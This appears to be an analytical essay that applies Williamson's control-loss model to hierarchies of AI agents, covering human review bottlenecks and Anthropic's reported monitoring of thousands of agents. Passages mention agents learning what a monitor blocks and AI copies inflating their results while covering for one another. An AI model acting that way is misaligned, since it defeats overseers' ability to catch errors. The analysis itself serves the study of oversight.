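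*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, by a different Liu (2026), states the classic view in its strongest form. It lists 22 properties of agent systems, such as the ambiguity of language and the limits of memory, and concludes that disorder in any such system grows exponentially unless something outside the agents restrains it. One table puts data consistency at 87 percent after two transfers, 74 percent after three, 52 percent after five and 24 percent after ten. Williamson's formula, with a fidelity of 0.85 and no loss at the first transfer, gives values within two percentage points of these.

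That would be the best evidence so far for equal loss at every link, but the paper does not describe the pipelines behind the table or how their consistency was measured. Its other figures are hard to trust. The text gives the growth rate of disorder as 0.0046 per round, while a graph gives it as 0.040 for an unprotected system. The paper defines disorder as a weighted average of three quantities that run from 0 to 1, so it cannot exceed 1 or keep growing exponentially. The author works for a company and recommends his own protocol as the remedy.

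The paper describes one relevant experiment, in which one agent passed a set of points to another. Between 85 and 96 percent of the points arrived, depending on the kind of message. Each trial covered a single transfer, so the results don't show whether the fifth transfer in a chain would preserve as much as the first.

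## What the models predict when AI layers are added

The experiments give only rough values for how much an AI link preserves, but Williamson's formula can be used to find the best depth for any value. The construction company had a fidelity of 90 percent, a span of ten and a relative cost of 0.5 (the wage as a share of what a fully controlled worker would bring in), and its best depth was about 5.5 layers. The table changes one of these numbers at a time. These results are new calculations from Williamson's formula, not ones he published, and they still assume that managers earn 1.6 times as much as their subordinates.

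| Change | Best number of layers | Cumulative control | Production workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 62% | 30,000 |
| Fidelity of 95% | 10.7 | 61% | 4.7 billion |
| Fidelity of 99% | 52 | 60% | about 10⁵¹ |
| Relative cost of 0.25 | 12.1 | 31% | 114 billion |
| Span of 5 | 3.3 | 79% | 40 |
| Span of 20 | 6.4 | 56% | 12 million |

The third company would have about ten times as many workers as the Earth has atoms. No such company could exist, so the table is useful only for showing the direction and strength of each change's effect on a company.

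### Better links pay for more layers

Raising fidelity from 90 to 99 percent cuts the loss at each link to a tenth and raises the best number of links about elevenfold. Cumulative control hardly changes, as Williamson's equation implied. A chief executive who installed better links to steer the company more closely, and then expanded it for profit, would steer it no more closely than before.

The rates measured so far would not support a deep hierarchy. Liu's agents kept a fact from one note to the next 88 percent of the time, and at that rate the best depth is 4.6 layers. At He's estimate of 54 percent, even one boss with ten workers loses money, because they would produce $536,000 of value for $580,000 in wages. Both rates measure how often facts survive a summary. They are uncertain stand-ins for Williamson's fidelity, because a worker who misses some facts may still do the right thing.

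### Cheaper workers and wider spans

The best depth depends heavily on the relative cost of a worker. Halving that cost adds 6.6 links at a fidelity of 90 percent and 69 links at 99 percent. At a relative cost of 0.25, more than two-thirds of the work departs from the plan at the best depth, but with workers this cheap the company still earns more than it would if it were smaller and better controlled.

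AI could cut the cost much further. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, the host of a podcast about AI, expects the cost of filling a role to fall to the cost of the computation, so that one more copy of an excellent engineer costs pennies. He also expects spending to concentrate at the top, and thinks a company like Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for its AI chief executive. In Williamson's formula, a fixed sum like this does not change the best depth, but the company has to be large enough to cover it. Spread over the million AI engineers that Patel imagines at Google, the $100 billion comes to $100,000 each a year.

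The effect of managers who can handle more subordinates depends on whether the company can choose its size. In Williamson's second version of the model, fidelity falls as a manager's span widens. If an AI manager can handle twenty subordinates as well as a person handles ten, a company that needs exactly 10,000 workers would widen its span from 6.1 to 9.1, use 4.2 links instead of 5.1, and raise cumulative control from 82 to 91 percent. A company that can choose its size would keep a span of about five and grow from 11 links to 45. In Goubko and Mishin's model, more capable managers also have wider spans.

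So a ministry that replaced some of its middle managers with AI systems doing the same job would probably become flatter and better controlled, while a company that used the same systems to expand might not. An AI layer that neither adds workers nor widens anyone's span only loses information. If the four-link company inserted an AI summarizer with 95 percent fidelity between the regional managers and the division heads, and changed nothing else, cumulative control would fall from 66 to 62 percent.

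### Why markets would stop the growth

These results assume that a company can sell any amount at the same price. With a relative cost of 0.25, the construction company would bring in about $3,600 trillion a year after paying for materials, roughly thirty times the world's annual output. Long before that, it would run out of buyers at its original price and would have to cut prices to find more.

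Goubko and Mishin represent a narrow market with a revenue curve that rises with the logarithm of output, so that each tenfold increase in output adds the same amount of money. With that curve in Williamson's formula, the best number of workers is

N = (π/w₀) × [(s − β)/s] × [ln(as)/ln s],

where π measures the size of the market and w₀ is a worker's wage. Fidelity now appears only in the last factor, which can never exceed 1. The table uses a market of the size that makes five layers best for the construction company as it stands.

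| Change | Best number of layers | Cumulative control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 66% |
| Fidelity of 95% | 5.0 | 81% |
| Fidelity of 99% | 5.0 | 96% |
| Worker's wage halved | 5.3 | 64% |

In a narrow market, better links improve control and leave depth almost unchanged. Halving the wage doubles the workforce, which adds only three-tenths of a link at a span of ten. The two tables show extremes. Real companies should fall in between, because most can sell more if they lower their prices somewhat. A company could escape a narrow market by making many different products, as Patel expects AI firms to do, but in Williamson's account its head would then have to spread the same attention over more subjects.

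Rivals would also push prices down. If every builder gets AI workers at half the cost and competition halves the price they can charge after materials, relative cost returns to 0.5 and the best depth to 5.5 layers. Only a company that gets the cheap workers before its competitors, or keeps competitors out, gets the deep hierarchy in the first table. One reader of Patel's essay replied that replacing engineers also removes some consumers. That would shrink the market unless the gains reached other customers.

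### When stray work does damage

Williamson assumes that work departing from the plan earns nothing and costs only its wages. A crew that raises columns on a weak foundation does worse than that, because somebody has to pull them down. Suppose that each unit of stray work does damage worth h. The damage comes to h for every unit that the workers fail to produce as planned, so the company's profit is

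(P − r)(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − h[sⁿ⁻¹ − (as)ⁿ⁻¹] − w₀sⁿ/(s − β).

Collecting the terms gives

(P − r + h)(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − [w₀s/(s − β) + h]sⁿ⁻¹.

This has the same form as before. Work that follows the plan is now worth h more, since it also avoids damage, and every worker costs h more. The best depth is therefore the one at which

aⁿ⁻¹ = [(w₀s/(s − β) + h)/(P − r + h)] × [ln s/ln(as)].

In the construction company, a worker who followed the plan all year would bring in $100,000 after materials.

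| Damage from a year of stray work | Best number of layers | Cumulative control |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.5 | 62% |
| $10,000 | 4.9 | 66% |
| $50,000 | 3.5 | 77% |
| $100,000 | 2.7 | 84% |

When stray work destroys as much value as good work creates, the best workforce size falls from 30,000 people to about 50. If stray work does more than $320,000 of damage a year, even a boss with ten workers loses money.

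Damage also limits how many layers a company should add as wages fall. Without damage, the best depth grows without limit as wages approach zero, because wasted work costs the company less and less. With damage of $100,000, the best depth is only 7.1 layers even if workers are free, because at least half of the work must follow the plan for the benefit to outweigh the harm. Better links still allow more depth. At 99 percent fidelity and the original wages, the company would have about 23 layers, but it would keep control at 80 percent instead of letting it fall to 60 percent.

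All this assumes that the company pays for the damage. If its customers or neighbors pay instead, the company makes its decisions as if h were zero. With five layers and 10,000 workers, it earns $61 million while 3,439 years of stray work do $344 million of damage to other people. Together, the company and the people it harms are $283 million worse off than if it had never started. If it had to pay for all the damage, its best choice would be three layers and a hundred workers, with a profit of about $270,000. Making it pay for a tenth of the damage would cut its profit to $27 million but leave it with five layers.

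Whether a company pays for the damage also affects whether it repairs its links. Raising fidelity from 90 to 95 percent in the company with five layers would bring another 1,584 workers' worth of labor into line with the plan. This is worth $158 million a year to a company that ignores the damage and $317 million to one that pays for it. Cheap AI workers widen the gap. If their relative cost is 0.25 and a company that ignores damage chooses its best depth, about two workers do harm at someone else's expense for every one who follows the plan.

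The law has not settled who would pay in that case, and *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) noted that rules on liability and insurance for AI systems had yet to be written. The model suggests that these rules will affect both how deep AI hierarchies become and who gets compensated. The model treats every stray unit as equally harmful, but real damage is probably much more uneven, with most stray work costing little and a few mistakes costing more than the company is worth. A company that can go bankrupt doesn't bear the full cost of such mistakes, even if the law holds it responsible.

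### The firm as a single mind

Some writers on AI reject the assumption in these calculations that every link must lose something. Patel, who developed his essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that a human chief executive receives filtered reports and cannot take in what hundreds of teams are doing. He proposes replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of the chief executive, who would review every piece of code and set the strategy for every product. The copies would share one set of goals, so none would slant a report to win promotion. A central AI would keep sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they had learned, through summaries, exchanges of internal representations or direct changes to its own weights (the numbers that store a model's learning). Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". By Coase's reasoning,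 companies with such low internal costs would grow much larger.

Patel gives himself only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work. Wei Dai made a narrower argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. If every worker in a company were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would avoid the costs of people wanting different things, such as monitoring, auditing and bargaining with private information. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* extends the idea to economics in general, which assumes that agents can't share their internal states and that passing on knowledge is slow and loses some of it. These assumptions may not hold for minds that can split, merge and copy their weights.

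Shared goals would remove the losses that Downs and Tirole describe, but not those that occur even when everyone wants the same thing. Two copies of one model have the same skills, but if one has read the pouring log and the other the payroll, only the first has the information about the frost. Dai's argument therefore leaves open, as Calvo and Wellisz's does, how the owner finds out what the workers should be doing.

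Shared goals are also dangerous if they are the wrong ones. If an AI has learned to make its results look better than they are, every copy will tend to do the same, and a copy checking another's report would have no reason to object. Even honest copies share most of their mistakes, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found when copies of one model estimated quantities. Patel's firm would have fewer internal disagreements, and so fewer chances to notice an error that all its layers share.

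To avoid the remaining losses, the copies would have to share everything they see as well as their goals. Liu's fresh agents offer some support for this, since they lost nothing when they received the complete record. But that record covered at most seven short attempts at one game, whereas Patel imagines a firm that turns trillions of tokens of data a day into plans. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimate that a model could consider at most about a million tokens at once, or a couple of thousand pages.

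A trillion tokens would fill that space a million times. Suppose a million copies each read one portion and wrote a thousand-token summary. A thousand more copies could read those summaries and condense them to the same length for the central AI. Only two links would separate the central AI from the copies that read the data, far fewer than a human organization of that size would need, but it would still read only a millionth as much text as had come in. It would learn about one weak foundation only if the summaries at both levels mentioned it. Larger memories would reduce the number of rounds of summarizing, but a firm that grew as fast as its AI's memory would need as many as before.

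Patel suggests that instead of summaries, models could pass each other their internal representations, which hold more information than words do. This could raise fidelity a good deal, but the central AI would still have to decide which of a million such messages to attend to. Patel adds in a footnote that people might want AI systems to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because compressing information forces the sender to work out what matters.

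Updating the central AI's weights directly would avoid messages altogether. Patel compares this with self-driving cars, where one model learns from the driving records of millions of drivers. Such training works well for patterns that recur in many records. It works less well for a fact that appears in only one log, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which language models struggle to learn rare facts. A central model trained on the logs of a million copies could learn a lot about how concrete usually sets and still learn nothing about the north wall.

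Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reach a conclusion close to Patel's with a formal model. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can plan an economy from the center, because too much of the relevant knowledge is local and hard to put into words. They think AI weakens both parts of this argument by recording knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and by letting a headquarters process more of it. In their model a headquarters deals directly with N local managers but can process the affairs of only K of them. It is better for the headquarters to own everything if

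λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Here λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value that the manager could obtain alone. For a construction company with ten sites and an α of 0.2, headquarters should take over if it can process all ten sites and coordination raises the value of effort by more than 24 percent. If it can process only five, the threshold rises to about 149 percent. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so central control may be worthwhile below it too.

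The model has no layers and no distorted messages. Headquarters either processes a site fully or learns nothing useful about it, and the fraction K/N plays the role of cumulative control in Williamson's model. If headquarters could process all ten sites but losses across four links cut the benefit of coordination to 66 percent, headquarters would have to raise the value of effort by about 90 percent before central ownership was sure to be worthwhile. The result therefore shows why a company would centralize if AI greatly improved control, but other evidence is needed to establish whether AI does.

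Their historical examples illustrate that improvement. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its headquarters, which could then see sales of each item as they happened and decide what each store should stock. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each store when to mix dough and which cookies to bake. Store managers no longer had to report this information or make these decisions. In both cases the information was simple, and tills recorded sales more accurately than managers could describe them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that rare situations, unreliable connections and signals that people perceive on the spot may keep some decisions local, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

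Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, is trying to build a company along these lines. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (Dorsey and Botha, 2026) describes hierarchy as a way to route information that companies needed only because one person can manage no more than a handful of others. Block intends to have an AI system build a continuously updated "world model" of the company from its messages, code, plans and decisions, so that employees can see what they need without asking a manager. Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the essay appeared weeks after Dorsey cut Block's staff by 40 percent. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the company has reduced its management layers to two or three and hopes to reach none.

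Dorsey and Botha say their plan requires employees' work to leave machine-readable records and the company to have reliable information about its customers, which Block gets from their payments. Block's staff work remotely and record most of what they do, but on a building site the frost would enter the model only if someone logged it. Payments show what customers did but not why. Once employees know that the system judges projects by their written records, they have the same reason to tidy those records as Downs's officials had to tidy their reports. Dorsey and Botha expect people to sense things the model can't perceive and to make the decisions where a mistake could be fatal to the company. They also expect parts of the change to break before they work.

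Even a perfectly informed firm would have to answer to someone outside it. Patel expects the information gap between managers and shareholders to become a more serious problem than it is today, because an AI management would know everything and shareholders would know roughly nothing. He also thinks that internal planning needs an outside test, which in a market is profit or loss. If all of a firm's layers shared the same mistaken belief, the firm would discover the mistake only when its sales fell, and it would never learn of harm that fell on people outside the firm.

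### How deep agent systems go now

Deployed agent systems look more like Williamson's firm than like Patel's. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the manual for OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, describes a chain of command in which the main agent can start other agents, which can start more, down to a default depth of five. Each agent sees reports only from its direct subordinates and combines them before reporting to its own superior. A finding at the lowest level therefore crosses five links to reach the main agent and a sixth to reach the user.

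By default, OpenClaw limits each agent to five active subordinates, to stop one agent from starting too many others. With five levels of subordinates, there would be 3,125 agents at the bottom and six links between them and the user. If each link kept 88 percent of the facts, as in Liu's relay, 46 percent would reach the user. At He's rate of 54 percent per link, about 2 percent would reach the user. A user can raise the limit to twenty subordinates, and three levels would then put 8,000 agents at the bottom with four links to the user. At 88 percent per link, 60 percent of the facts would arrive, if an agent reads twenty reports as carefully as five.

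Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, also allows nesting. Kno2gether, a publisher of guides to AI tools, quotes a line from the June 2026 release notes that limits it to five levels, and adds that Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, has a setting for the depth. In the Claude Code manual, Anthropic recommends using a subordinate agent for work that would flood the main conversation with search results and logs the user won't need again. Each subordinate works from its own separate text and returns only a summary, so the extra layer omits information on purpose.

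Few users come near these limits. The deepest chains in the sessions He examined had two links, one between agents and one to the user.

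## What the models predict when reports outgrow the human reader

At the last link in these systems a person reads, and a person can read only so many pages in a day. Suppose that N agents each write v pages a day and that the person at the top reads C pages. The agents write N × v pages between them. If every page holds about the same amount of detail, the share of the detail that reaches the person is at most

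C / (N × v).

The number of layers does not appear in this formula. Intermediaries can deliver less than the maximum, for example by repeating one another, but they can't give the person more time to read.

If 30,000 agents write a page each and the person reads 100 pages, one page in 300 gets through. The reports cross five links at a span of 10 and three at a span of 32. If a language model can consider a couple of thousand pages at once, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimate, they would cross two at a span of 2,000. The table assumes that every intermediary shortens what it receives by the same factor, and that each link garbles 5 percent of what it carries.

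| Span | Links | Intermediaries | Each intermediary passes on | Pages the person reads | Accurate pages among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3,333 | 1 page in 4 | 100 | 77 |
| 32 | 3 | 968 | 1 page in 17 | 100 | 86 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 15 | 1 page in 300 | 100 | 90 |

Downs's officials each cut a fixed half, whereas these intermediaries divide the same total amount of cutting among themselves. Depth still affects accuracy and determines who does the selecting. At a span of 10, the engineer's finding about the foundation must be selected for four reports in a row, mostly by people or agents who have seen only a few neighboring sites. At a span of 2,000, a single manager makes the choice. That manager could notice that weak concrete appeared wherever crews poured in frost, but if the manager thinks frost is unimportant, nobody further up can correct the mistake.

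The formula overstates the loss when reports repeat one another. If 29,900 agents report that nothing went wrong, one sentence can summarize them all, and the person has time to read nearly all of the other hundred reports in full. The formula is most accurate for details that appear only once, such as the unsampled north wall.

### Ten times the output

If the company runs ten times as many agents, they write 300,000 pages a day, and one page in 3,000 reaches the human reader. At a span of 10, the chain also gains a sixth link. If the original 30,000 agents write ten pages each instead, the share falls just as far without a new link. To keep reading one page in 300, the person would have to read 1,000 pages a day, which takes 33 hours at two minutes a page. Ten people could split the reading, but each would know only a tenth of the material, and they would have to report to somebody who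 reads 100 pages.

Managers that can read more don't solve this. Replacing the managers at a span of 10 with fifteen that each read 2,000 pages removes three links and raises the number of accurate pages from 77 to 90, but the person still reads only 100 of the 30,000 pages. Even a single AI manager that read every report would pass on only 100 pages, and it would have chosen all of them.

One page per agent is also a low estimate if the person wants to see the record of what each agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, analyzes 6,390 transcripts of AI agent tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At thirty pages each, 30,000 transcripts would come to 900,000 pages, and a person who read 100 of those pages would see one in 9,000. Reading the study's 6,390 transcripts at that length would take more than five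 years at 100 pages a day.

### What good selection can save

The share of pages that reaches the reader matters less if it includes the important ones. Suppose that one report in a thousand describes a danger, and that an automated filter flags 90 percent of those reports but also some harmless ones. Each report is one page long, and the person reads up to 100 flagged reports a day, chosen at random if there are more. The table shows how many reports of danger the person sees.

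| Filter | 30,000 reports, 30 dangerous | 300,000 reports, 300 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flags 1% of harmless reports | 8 | 8 |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless reports | 27 | 47 |
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 100 |

Even a crude filter lets the person see about eighty times as many of the real dangers. But once flagged reports fill the day, further output only adds dangers the person never hears about, which rise from 22 to 292 a day with the crude filter. In the last row, there are more real dangers than the person can read about, so no filter is good enough and the agents themselves would have to cause fewer.

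How much this matters depends on why the person is reading. A chief executive who wants the best design for a bridge needs only one proposal, so receiving ten times as many helps, provided that someone can recognize the good ones. But 270,000 further reports on foundations don't help a chief executive who has to answer for every foundation, because the company would not otherwise have built the foundations they describe.

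Selection also becomes harder when text takes little effort to produce. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) describes how reviewers of scientific papers used clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a long description as a sign of careful method. Those signs worked while writing well took effort. He argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and he wants reviewers to disregard the writing almost entirely. A manager choosing among site reports would lose the same signs, because a thick, careful report would no longer show even that an engineer had spent a day on it.

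### Approving without checking

The person at the top usually has to approve proposals as well as read reports. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes it, and his superior may investigate for herself. If she finds out which project is best for her, she orders it, whatever he has proposed. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because some of the alternatives would do serious harm and she can't tell which.

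Suppose the best repair for each site is worth $100,000 to the construction company, while the repair a site manager prefers is worth $60,000 on average. Let E be the probability that the superior investigates successfully, and suppose that the site manager has a proposal 80 percent of the time. The average repair is then worth

E × $100,000 + (1 − E) × 0.8 × $60,000.

A superior who can investigate 100 proposals a day and receives 100 gets the full $100,000 from each. If she receives 30,000, E is 1/300 and she gets about $48,200 from each. She signs every approval but makes only one decision in 300. No subordinate has disobeyed her, and her formal authority has not changed.

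Aghion and Tirole think some overload is desirable. A site manager who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to look for a good repair. Suppose he has an 80 percent chance of finding one if she never investigates, and that this chance falls in proportion to the share of sites she investigates. His preferred repair is worth $90,000 to the company, and the one she finds by investigating is worth $100,000. The company then gains an average of $72,000 a site if she investigates none, about $65,300 if she investigates a third, and $100,000 if she investigates them all. A superior with too many subordinates can't interfere often, so her subordinates expect their work to count and try harder. Aghion and Tirole conclude that at the best span of control, one more subordinate would reduce profit if the others didn't respond by trying harder. If the subordinates were AI agents that searched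 equally hard whether or not anyone overruled them, overload would only reduce profit.

Overload can also make subordinates less forthcoming. A subordinate in the model may know something that would make the superior's investigation easier, such as which few repairs are worth considering. He tells her only if the benefit he gets from her best repair, as a fraction of what he gets from his own, is greater than his chance of having a proposal. A site manager who gets 60 percent as much from her choice as from his own and has a proposal 80 percent of the time keeps quiet. When she investigates less, he looks harder for proposals and has more to lose by helping her. He would therefore benefit from sending her a longer report than she has time to check.

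Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose that a repair earns money every day until some deadline, that the superior has a one-in-ten chance each day of working out the best repair, and that the proposed one earns 60 percent as much. If she waits a day, she loses a day of the proposed repair's earnings but has a one-in-ten chance of earning the other 40 percent on every remaining day. She should approve at once if the deadline is 15 days away or less, because at 15 days the expected gain from waiting, 0.1 × 0.4 × 15, only equals the 0.6 she would lose. If her subordinates have better judgment and their proposal earns 90 percent as much as the best repair, she has less reason to check it and should approve at once up to 90 days before the deadline.

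All this assumes that approving an unread proposal is better than rejecting it. If stray work does enough damage, the superior should reject whatever she hasn't read, and the company can do only 100 repairs a day, however many agents propose them.

Liability law may influence that choice. Aghion and Tirole report that legal specialists increasingly wanted liability to reflect real authority, so that directors and parent companies would be more liable if they oversaw fewer activities. Under that rule, a company that gave each supervisor more agents would be liable for less of the damage those agents did. The construction company chose a deeper hierarchy when other people paid for its stray work, so such a rule could encourage companies to overload their supervisors.

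### A company that doubled its output

One software company has faced this choice between approving and waiting. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI tools. He measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. (This He is not the one who modeled trees of agents.)

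| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The omission formula fits the review data fairly well. If each reviewer had kept commenting on as many pull requests as before, the share with comments would have fallen to 39 × 1.5 / 3.1, or 19 percent, close to the observed 21. The median reviewer did comment on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of code that received comments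 probably fell further, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

At first the company delayed the work. When delays peaked in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion. The delay then shrank because more changes bypassed the reviewers. Among pull requests that still received comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before output rose. Late in the period, the company was approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

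The figures for quality are reassuring but incomplete. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this if authors and reviewers wanted much the same things, since unchecked proposals would then do little harm. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

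The study measures attention only indirectly, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and a comment may concern only a misspelled name. It also doesn't measure a chain, because each review is one link between colleagues and the data don't show what the reviewers' managers knew. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound. They did not assign the tools at random, and after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times, not 2.09.

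Anthropic has met the same limit. Human code review is now the company's bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Decoder relates this to Amdahl's law, by which the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, writing it instantly lets the same people finish at most five times as many changes.

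### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published measurements of the pace of AI development, including how it supervises its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, which is too fast for a person to take part. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 700 a day.

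A second system examines transcripts afterward. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that this system flags one or two cases in every thousand. If that is a share of all transcripts, the system examines 50 to 100 million a week, and people see about one in every 1 to 2 million.

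At thirty pages each, fifty transcripts come to 1,500 pages a week, which three people could read at 100 pages a day each, so people can probably read what reaches them. It's unclear from the figure of fifty whether only that many cases a week deserve human attention or whether Anthropic set the threshold to suit the number of reviewers. In the filter example, a person with the crude filter reads 100 pages a day whether 22 or 292 dangers go unseen.

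The number of agents is also an imperfect guide to the number of pages. Thirty thousand agents were running at one moment, and each might finish in minutes or work for days. Some may write nothing for people, and others a great deal. Someone who reads 100 pages a day sees one page in 300 only if each agent writes one page a day, and Anthropic did not measure whether they do.

The rate of blocked actions is hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that a subordinate who expects to be overruled won't make the proposal. One blocked action in 47,000 could mean that the agents seldom try anything objectionable, that they have learned what the monitor stops, or that the monitor misses most objectionable actions. Infobae says that Anthropic tracks coverage, delay and the rate at which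 cases move up for further review. These measures describe the monitoring system's work but don't include the number of harmful actions it missed. To find that number, someone would have to check a sample of the record independently.

Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On the scale it used, "leads" means that the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The supervisor has formal authority over all of this work. Whether real authority has moved depends on how much of the work the supervisor understands before approving it, which the 26 percent doesn't measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had warned in March that existing data might not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research was keeping pace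 with its acceleration.

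## Organizational designs that reduce the loss

### Fewer links and wider spans

The simplest way to lose less information between layers is to have fewer layers. Each layer removed is one less place where somebody can mistype a figure, drop a detail or soften bad news, so a flatter organization reduces random error, omission and shared bias together. It can't correct a mistake the engineer makes before the first report leaves the site.

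Wider spans leave each manager less time per subordinate. If the construction company widens its span from 10 to 22, it needs three links instead of four to reach 10,000 workers. At a fidelity of 90 percent, four links preserve 66 percent of what the top intends, and three links preserve as much only if each has a fidelity of at least 87 percent. In the second version of Williamson's model, where fidelity falls steeply as spans widen, a span of 22 would lower fidelity to 60 percent per link, and three links would preserve only 22 percent. The company could probably widen its spans this far if its managers mostly forward standard forms, but probably not if they judge unusual cases. Downs accepted that bureaus can be flat or tall, but thought it fruitless to look for a large one without the tensions of hierarchy.

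### A second route to the top

Downs also defended keeping redundant information channels and bypassing intermediate levels, though both practices look inefficient. He considered them necessary because top officials otherwise can't check how much the official channels distort information.

Suppose a warning has to cross five links, each of which passes it on 90 percent of the time. It reaches the top 59 percent of the time. If the company adds a second such chain that fails independently of the first, both chains lose the warning 17 percent of the time (0.41 × 0.41), so it arrives at least once 83 percent of the time. To match that with one chain, the company would have to cut the loss at every link from 10 percent to less than 4.

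The second chain adds nothing if the two always fail together, for example because managers in both know that the chief executive has promised an opening date. The warning then still arrives 59 percent of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, it arrives 71 percent of the time. Chains that look separate may also share links. If both start from the same engineer's note and end with the same assistant, who prepares the chief executive's papers, only three links are duplicated, and the warning arrives 75 percent of the time.

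Comparing the two chains also gives the check that Downs wanted. If 100 warnings start at the bottom in a year, each chain delivers about 59, and about 35 arrive by both. The chief executive sees 83 different warnings and doesn't know that there were 100, but can estimate the total as 59 × 59 / 35, or about 99. This works only if the chains lose warnings independently, as they tend to when the losses are careless. If both lose the same 41 warnings because they share a slant, the formula gives 59, and the chief executive concludes that nothing is missing.

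Redundancy creates work beyond the second set of reports. Nearly half of the warnings arrive by only one chain, and somebody has to find out whether the other chain dropped them or the first one made them up. People may also take less care when they know someone else is reporting the same thing. If this lowered each chain's delivery rate from 59 to 36 percent, two chains would deliver no more warnings than one careful chain. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, asked whether such arrangements are wasteful duplication or a hedge against political uncertainty, and the arithmetic is consistent with either answer.

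Bypassing layers is cheaper, because it shortens the path only for selected messages. A letter from the engineer to the chief executive crosses one link instead of four and avoids the managers whose careers the news might damage. But if all 10,000 workers wrote once a week, 2,000 letters would arrive every working day, so this works only if people do it rarely. It also threatens the bypassed managers, who may hire weaker people or stop training their staff if they fear that a talented subordinate will use the direct line to win their job.

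The top can also bypass a manager by examining the original work. *Value of Middle Managers* (Honryo and Miura, 2023) models a boss who has to approve or reject a project and can either rely on a biased manager's account of it or pay to investigate it herself. Suppose that half of all projects would earn $100,000, the other half would lose $100,000, and the manager recommends every good project and half of the bad ones. One recommended project in three is bad, so investigating saves the boss about $33,000 per recommendation on average. It would save her nothing if the manager recommended only good projects. Investigating is therefore worth more when the manager is more biased, but the boss may not know how biased he is until she has investigated.

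### Two chains of command

A dual hierarchy adds a second set of supervisors who carry news upward, as a second reporting channel does, and also pass orders down. For example, safety inspectors may work beside the site managers but answer to their own superiors. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (Evans, 1984) uses Williamson's model to simulate this design in organizations with 3 to 11 levels. It compares the design with mentoring and with close working relationships between superiors and selected subordinates, which Evans calls cadres.

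The table is a separate calculation from Williamson's formula and does not reproduce Evans's results. It assumes a fidelity of 90 percent, chains that fail independently, and instructions that may go missing but never contradict each other. In the last column, the managers of the two chains compare the instructions they have received at every level, and either can supply what the other has lost.

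| Levels | One chain | Two chains that meet only at the ends | Two chains that compare notes at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 66% | 88% | 96% |
| 7 | 53% | 78% | 94% |
| 11 | 35% | 58% | 90% |

Sending an instruction down two separate chains helps little in a very deep organization, because each chain has usually lost it by the end. It works much better if managers in the two chains compare what they received at every level, because they can then correct a loss in one chain before the other loses the instruction too.

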